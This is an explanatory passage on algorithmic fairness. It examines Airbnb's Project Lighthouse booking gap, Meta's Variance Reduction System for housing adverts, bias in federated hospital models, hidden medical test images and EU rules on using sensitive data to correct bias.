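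Other projects have only checked for disparities. LinkedIn's encrypted tests found no significant disparity to correct. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses secure computation to measure pay gaps by gender and race, as He and colleagues mention. This shows that the method is feasible, but measuring pay gaps doesn't by itself reduce them.

### Airbnb's booking gap

Airbnb lets travellers book stays with private hosts, some of whom had turned guests away because of their skin colour. In 2020 the company launched Project Lighthouse to measure racial disparities in the US. Hosts react to what they see, so the project uses perceived race, the race someone would guess from a guest's photograph and first name.

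*Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the data Airbnb shares. Airbnb first counts each guest's accepted and rejected requests. It then coarsens or removes some counts until at least k guests share each remaining combination, a standard called k-anonymity. Otherwise, a guest with 11 acceptances and one rejection might be the only person with that record.

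Airbnb also sends photographs and first names to an outside research partner, which assigns a perceived race to each pair. Encryption prevents Airbnb from later retrieving that identifiable file and linking it to the anonymised counts. But if five guests have the same counts and the partner labels all five as Black, anyone who knows one guest's counts also learns that guest's label. Airbnb therefore alters some labels so that every group of guests with the same counts contains more than one label.

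In simulations, anonymising the data made the smallest change that Airbnb could reliably detect up to 20% larger. Airbnb would need about 44% more data to offset a 20% increase, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision (1.2² = 1.44).

The main outcome is the booking success rate, the share of attempts that end in a confirmed reservation after a guest clicks "Reserve". These are the rates from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), with the failure rates they imply:

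| Perceived race | Success, 2021 | Success, 2023 | Failure, 2021 | Failure, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Gap (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests, according to Fortune (2022), so the 2.7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Airbnb describes the gap as nearly cut in half, but the relative difference changed much less. Black guests' booking attempts were 46% more likely to fail than White guests' in 2021 and 37% more likely in 2023. If everyone's failure rate had fallen in the same proportion as White guests' did, the gap would still have shrunk to about 1.7 percentage points. Roughly three-quarters of the narrowing therefore reflects a general improvement in booking success.

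Airbnb credits several changes. One made it easier to use Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without asking the host. Some hosts had allowed it only for guests whose past hosts had all recommended them, and Airbnb broadened its definition of a good record. Project Lighthouse had found that guests perceived to be Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, so Airbnb made it easier for guests travelling with others to get them. Another change made pending requests more prominent, and fewer went unanswered.

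Changes like these can reduce the gap without changing how hosts treat anyone. Suppose hosts approve 85% of Black guests' requests and 90% of White guests', and half of each group's bookings go through Instant Book, which accepts everyone. The overall success rates are 92.5% and 95%, a gap of 2.5 points. If Instant Book's share rises to 70%, the rates become 95.5% and 97%, and the gap falls to 1.5 points. Guests benefit, but a model trained on the hosts' decisions would learn the same prejudice.

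The evidence that Airbnb's changes caused the improvement is also fairly weak. The company compared two years without a control group, and travel in 2021 was unusual because of the pandemic. Privacy and civil-rights experts, including some from Harvard and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reviewed the measurement method, but Airbnb calculated the results itself and reported no outside check of them in its update. In September 2026, Airbnb's anti-discrimination page still featured the 2024 report, so the 2023 rates appear to be the latest available.

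### Meta's housing adverts

Meta's case involved a court, a paid reviewer and an independent test. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms showed housing adverts to a different mix of people from the mix advertisers had targeted. Meta settled within days, paying the legal maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreeing to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

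"Variance" here means the share of an advert's showings that would have to move between groups to match its eligible audience. That audience consists of the people who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any advert on Meta, counted by how many adverts they saw. Suppose it is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% White and 10% other, but the advert's showings are 30%, 20%, 42% and 8%. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

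½ × (10 + 0 + 8 + 2) = 10%

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta reduces it. Whenever there is space on someone's screen, adverts compete for it in an automatic auction. The advert with the highest total of bid plus quality score wins, and the VRS can multiply the bid. For example, an advert with a bid of 2 and a quality score of 1 has a total of 3, so it would lose to a rival with a total of 3.4. If the VRS multiplies its bid by 1.3, its total rises to 3.6 and it wins.

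The software that decides when to adjust a bid receives a numerical profile of the viewer and a noisy measurement of which groups have seen too few or too many of the showings so far. It learns from these which adjustments tend to restore the balance. It doesn't receive the viewer's race or gender, and the profile is built without them. Meta estimates the racial mix from surnames and postal areas, as LinkedIn does.

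In a two-week randomised test, the version of Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) that could both raise and lower bids reduced the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for estimated race. Meta launched the VRS for US housing adverts in January 2023 and had extended it to US employment and credit adverts by October (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

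The settlement required a reviewer to verify that enough adverts stayed within the limits. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for adverts with at least 300 showings between May and August 2024:

| Limit on variance | Required share of adverts | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
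| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

About one housing advert in six still exceeded the 10% limit for race. If the VRS achieved the same reductions in 2024 as in Meta's earlier test, then without it about 35% of housing adverts would have exceeded the limit for race and about 27% would have exceeded the limit for sex. These estimates are rough because the test and the review covered different periods.

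Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but that mainly confirms the arithmetic. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the government's consent, and gave it totals for each advert. Guidehouse had no individual records from the period, so it made artificial data to test the sampling, the noise added for privacy and the race estimates. It found that the results depended on how probable a race had to be before Meta counted it, but considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable.

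For a more independent check, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought adverts like any other customer. They ran 36 pairs, spending up to $20 on each advert over 24 hours. In each pair, they ran one advert normally and labelled the other as a housing advert, which switched on the VRS. The adverts were actually for things like golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta can reject unlabelled housing adverts. They built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which include race.

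All 18 adverts that the team used to measure race had a variance above 10% without the VRS. With it, all 18 were below 10%, and 15 were below 5%. Gender variance was already within 5% in 15 of 18 cases, so there was less to improve.

Part of the racial result follows from the method. The researchers couldn't see the eligible audience, so they estimated its racial mix by averaging the audiences of the adverts that ran with the VRS. Those audiences were therefore bound to be close to the estimate on average. But averaging doesn't explain why every one of them fell within 10 points of it, which is good evidence that the VRS counteracts the skew caused by an advert's content.

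The VRS changed who saw adverts much less for employment and credit than for housing. Without the VRS, about 60–65% of the showings of the hair-product advert went to Black users. The share fell to 43–44% when the team labelled it as a housing advert, but only to 55–60% when they labelled it as an employment or credit advert. The settlement sets targets only for housing. The comparison used one advert, repeated three times in each category, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

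The VRS also reduced adverts' average reach by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it, which is called levelling down. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits an advertiser's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost.

The settlement's targets also leave gaps:

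- They count showings instead of people. An advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no gender variance if the eligible audience were evenly split.
- They count small and large adverts equally. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so Meta could meet an 81% target while leaving most showings unadjusted. There is no evidence that it has done so.
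- They treat race and gender separately. If half of an advert's showings went to Black men and half to White women, it could meet both targets without any Black women seeing it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the VRS doesn't address disability or national origin.

Timmaraju and colleagues classify the VRS as post-processing because it changes the ranking of adverts after other models have scored them. More balanced advert delivery could eventually give those models more balanced training data, but nobody has reported testing this.

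Little is known about the system's recent performance. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. Its case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the last covering the summer of 2024. *Into the Unknown* (May 2026) describes the VRS as still operating for housing, employment and credit. The paper appeared a month before oversight was due to end, so it can't show whether Meta has kept the same targets since.

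### Training a model without pooling records

Airbnb and Meta shared data to measure a disparity. Hospitals can also use protected data to train a model, through federated learning, which lets them build one model together while each keeps its patients' records. In the usual version:

1. A coordinator sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a short time.
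3. The hospitals return the updated parameters, the numbers that determine the model's predictions, but not the records.
4. The coordinator averages the parameters, usually giving hospitals with more records more weight.
5. The coordinator sends the new model back, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

Suppose one hospital has 8,000 patients and two others have 1,000 each. After a round of training, the large hospital returns 0.2 for a certain parameter and each small hospital returns 0.7. The weighted average is

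0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.30

With equal weights, it would be 0.53. If the small hospitals treat most of a minority group's patients, the usual weighting keeps the model close to one that suits the large hospital. Equal weights would give those patients more influence, but the estimate from each of their hospitals would be less precise.

Federated learning can train a model on records from patients it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't ensure that the model works well for them. The parameters that sites share can reveal information about those records, so projects often add encryption or differential privacy.

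One of the best-known medical examples, *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan and colleagues, 2021), trained a model across 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen patients would need. The model scored an average of 16% higher on a standard measure of accuracy than models trained at single sites. This is strong evidence that hospitals can train a useful model together. But it doesn't show that the model became less biased, because average accuracy across sites can rise while accuracy for one racial group stays the same or falls.

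Federated learning can also spread bias. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023), Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri found that a few participants whose data were biased against an under-represented group could pass that bias to the rest through the shared model. So a hospital with good records could end up with a less fair model than it would have trained alone.

### When more hospitals make a model worse

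Some evidence suggests that combining data sources reduces bias. For *CheXclusion* (2020), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models to detect disease on each of three public collections of chest X-rays, and on all three combined. The models trained on the combined collection had the smallest disparities between patient groups in how often they caught a disease. Only one of the three collections recorded race, so the result for combined data covers only sex and age. The images were public, so the study tested the value of varied data but not any method of protecting it.

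Sharing data can easily make a model more biased if hospitals record illness differently. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups, A and B, have a disease, and two hospitals detect every case in group A. Hospital 1 also detects every case in group B, so it records 200 of its 1,000 group B patients as ill. Hospital 2 has 3,000 group B patients, but its doctors test only half of those who are ill, so it records 300 cases instead of 600.

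| Training data | Recorded illness, group A | Recorded illness, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 alone | 20% | 20% |
| Both hospitals | 20% | 12.5% |

Adding hospital 2 quadruples the data on group B but makes the model worse for that group. If doctors offer a scan to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, a typical patient from group B would qualify under the model trained only on hospital 1, which predicts a 20% risk, but not under the model trained on both hospitals, which predicts 12.5%. Federated learning wouldn't help, because averaging the hospitals' separate estimates of 20% and 10%, with weights of one-quarter and three-quarters, also gives 12.5%.

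Adding data from another hospital can make a model perform worse for some patients, even if the labels are correct. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays from pairs of hospitals, using four public collections and nine kinds of label. In 43% of cases, a model trained on data from both hospitals performed worse for the worst-served group across the two hospitals than a model trained on data from only one.

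The researchers attribute this to the models learning to recognise the hospital from irrelevant features of the image. Suppose 30% of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and 5% of the other's do, and a patient's X-ray has a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. A model that recognises the hospital will estimate the patient's risk at 56% at the first hospital and 14% at the second. Those estimates may be right on average, but the model will miss more of the sick patients at the second hospital. If that hospital serves most of a city's immigrants, most of the missed diagnoses will be among them.

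Compton and colleagues studied differences between hospitals, not between racial groups, so the 43% figure doesn't measure how often adding data increases racial bias. It does show that adding another source may not help, so developers should compare each group's results before and after adding one.

### Hidden medical images

That comparison is more credible if the test data are hidden from developers, as they are in NIST's face recognition tests. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a US collection begun during the Covid-19 pandemic, publishes most of its images for research and keeps the rest hidden for independent tests. It divides incoming images so that both sets have a similar mix of patients by traits such as age, sex and race.

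The centre can then score a model separately for each group. But because the hidden images match the published ones, they have the same gaps in coverage. A group that makes up 2% of the published images will make up about 2% of the hidden ones. If a model detects 80% of a group's cases, the margin of error with 500 cases is about 3.5 percentage points either way. With 50 cases, it is about 11 points, enough to hide a serious disparity. Hiding the images also doesn't correct wrong diagnoses in their labels.

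There doesn't seem to be a published case in which a developer learned of a racial gap from these hidden images, changed its model, and then narrowed the gap on a second hidden test. The collection has shown that testing medical models on hidden images is feasible, but its effect on bias is unknown.

### What European law allows

Developers outside the US often lack the kind of racial data that Airbnb and Meta estimated. The EU's data protection law generally prohibits processing information about ethnicity, health or sexual orientation without a specific justification such as consent. The AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include hiring software.

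Article 10 of the Act requires the data used to build such systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Its fifth paragraph allows a provider to use sensitive data to correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must also restrict access to the sensitive data, document why it needs them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

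The Act makes outside evaluation harder because, as a condition of this exception, other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data. He et al. suggest complying through secure computation, in which each party would hold only pieces of data that are meaningless on their own. Whether an encrypted piece counts as sensitive data is a legal question. An evaluator could avoid the issue by collecting data directly from volunteers, but the volunteers may not be representative.

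The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and extending the bias exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI without developing it. The text and timetable adopted in 2024 may therefore no longer be current. Both versions of the exception let companies use sensitive data to look for bias, but that doesn't by itself guarantee a less biased model.

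The Digital Services Act gives outsiders a separate route to data held by online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request unpublished data from these platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. These include risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so a researcher could ask for records of who saw which job adverts. The regulator can require the researcher to analyse the data in a secure environment.

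This could remove one weakness of the Meta case, in which the company chose which totals its reviewer saw and independent researchers had to buy adverts to learn more. But platforms can't share ethnicity data that many European users have never given them, and Meta's method for estimating race depends on US census tables.
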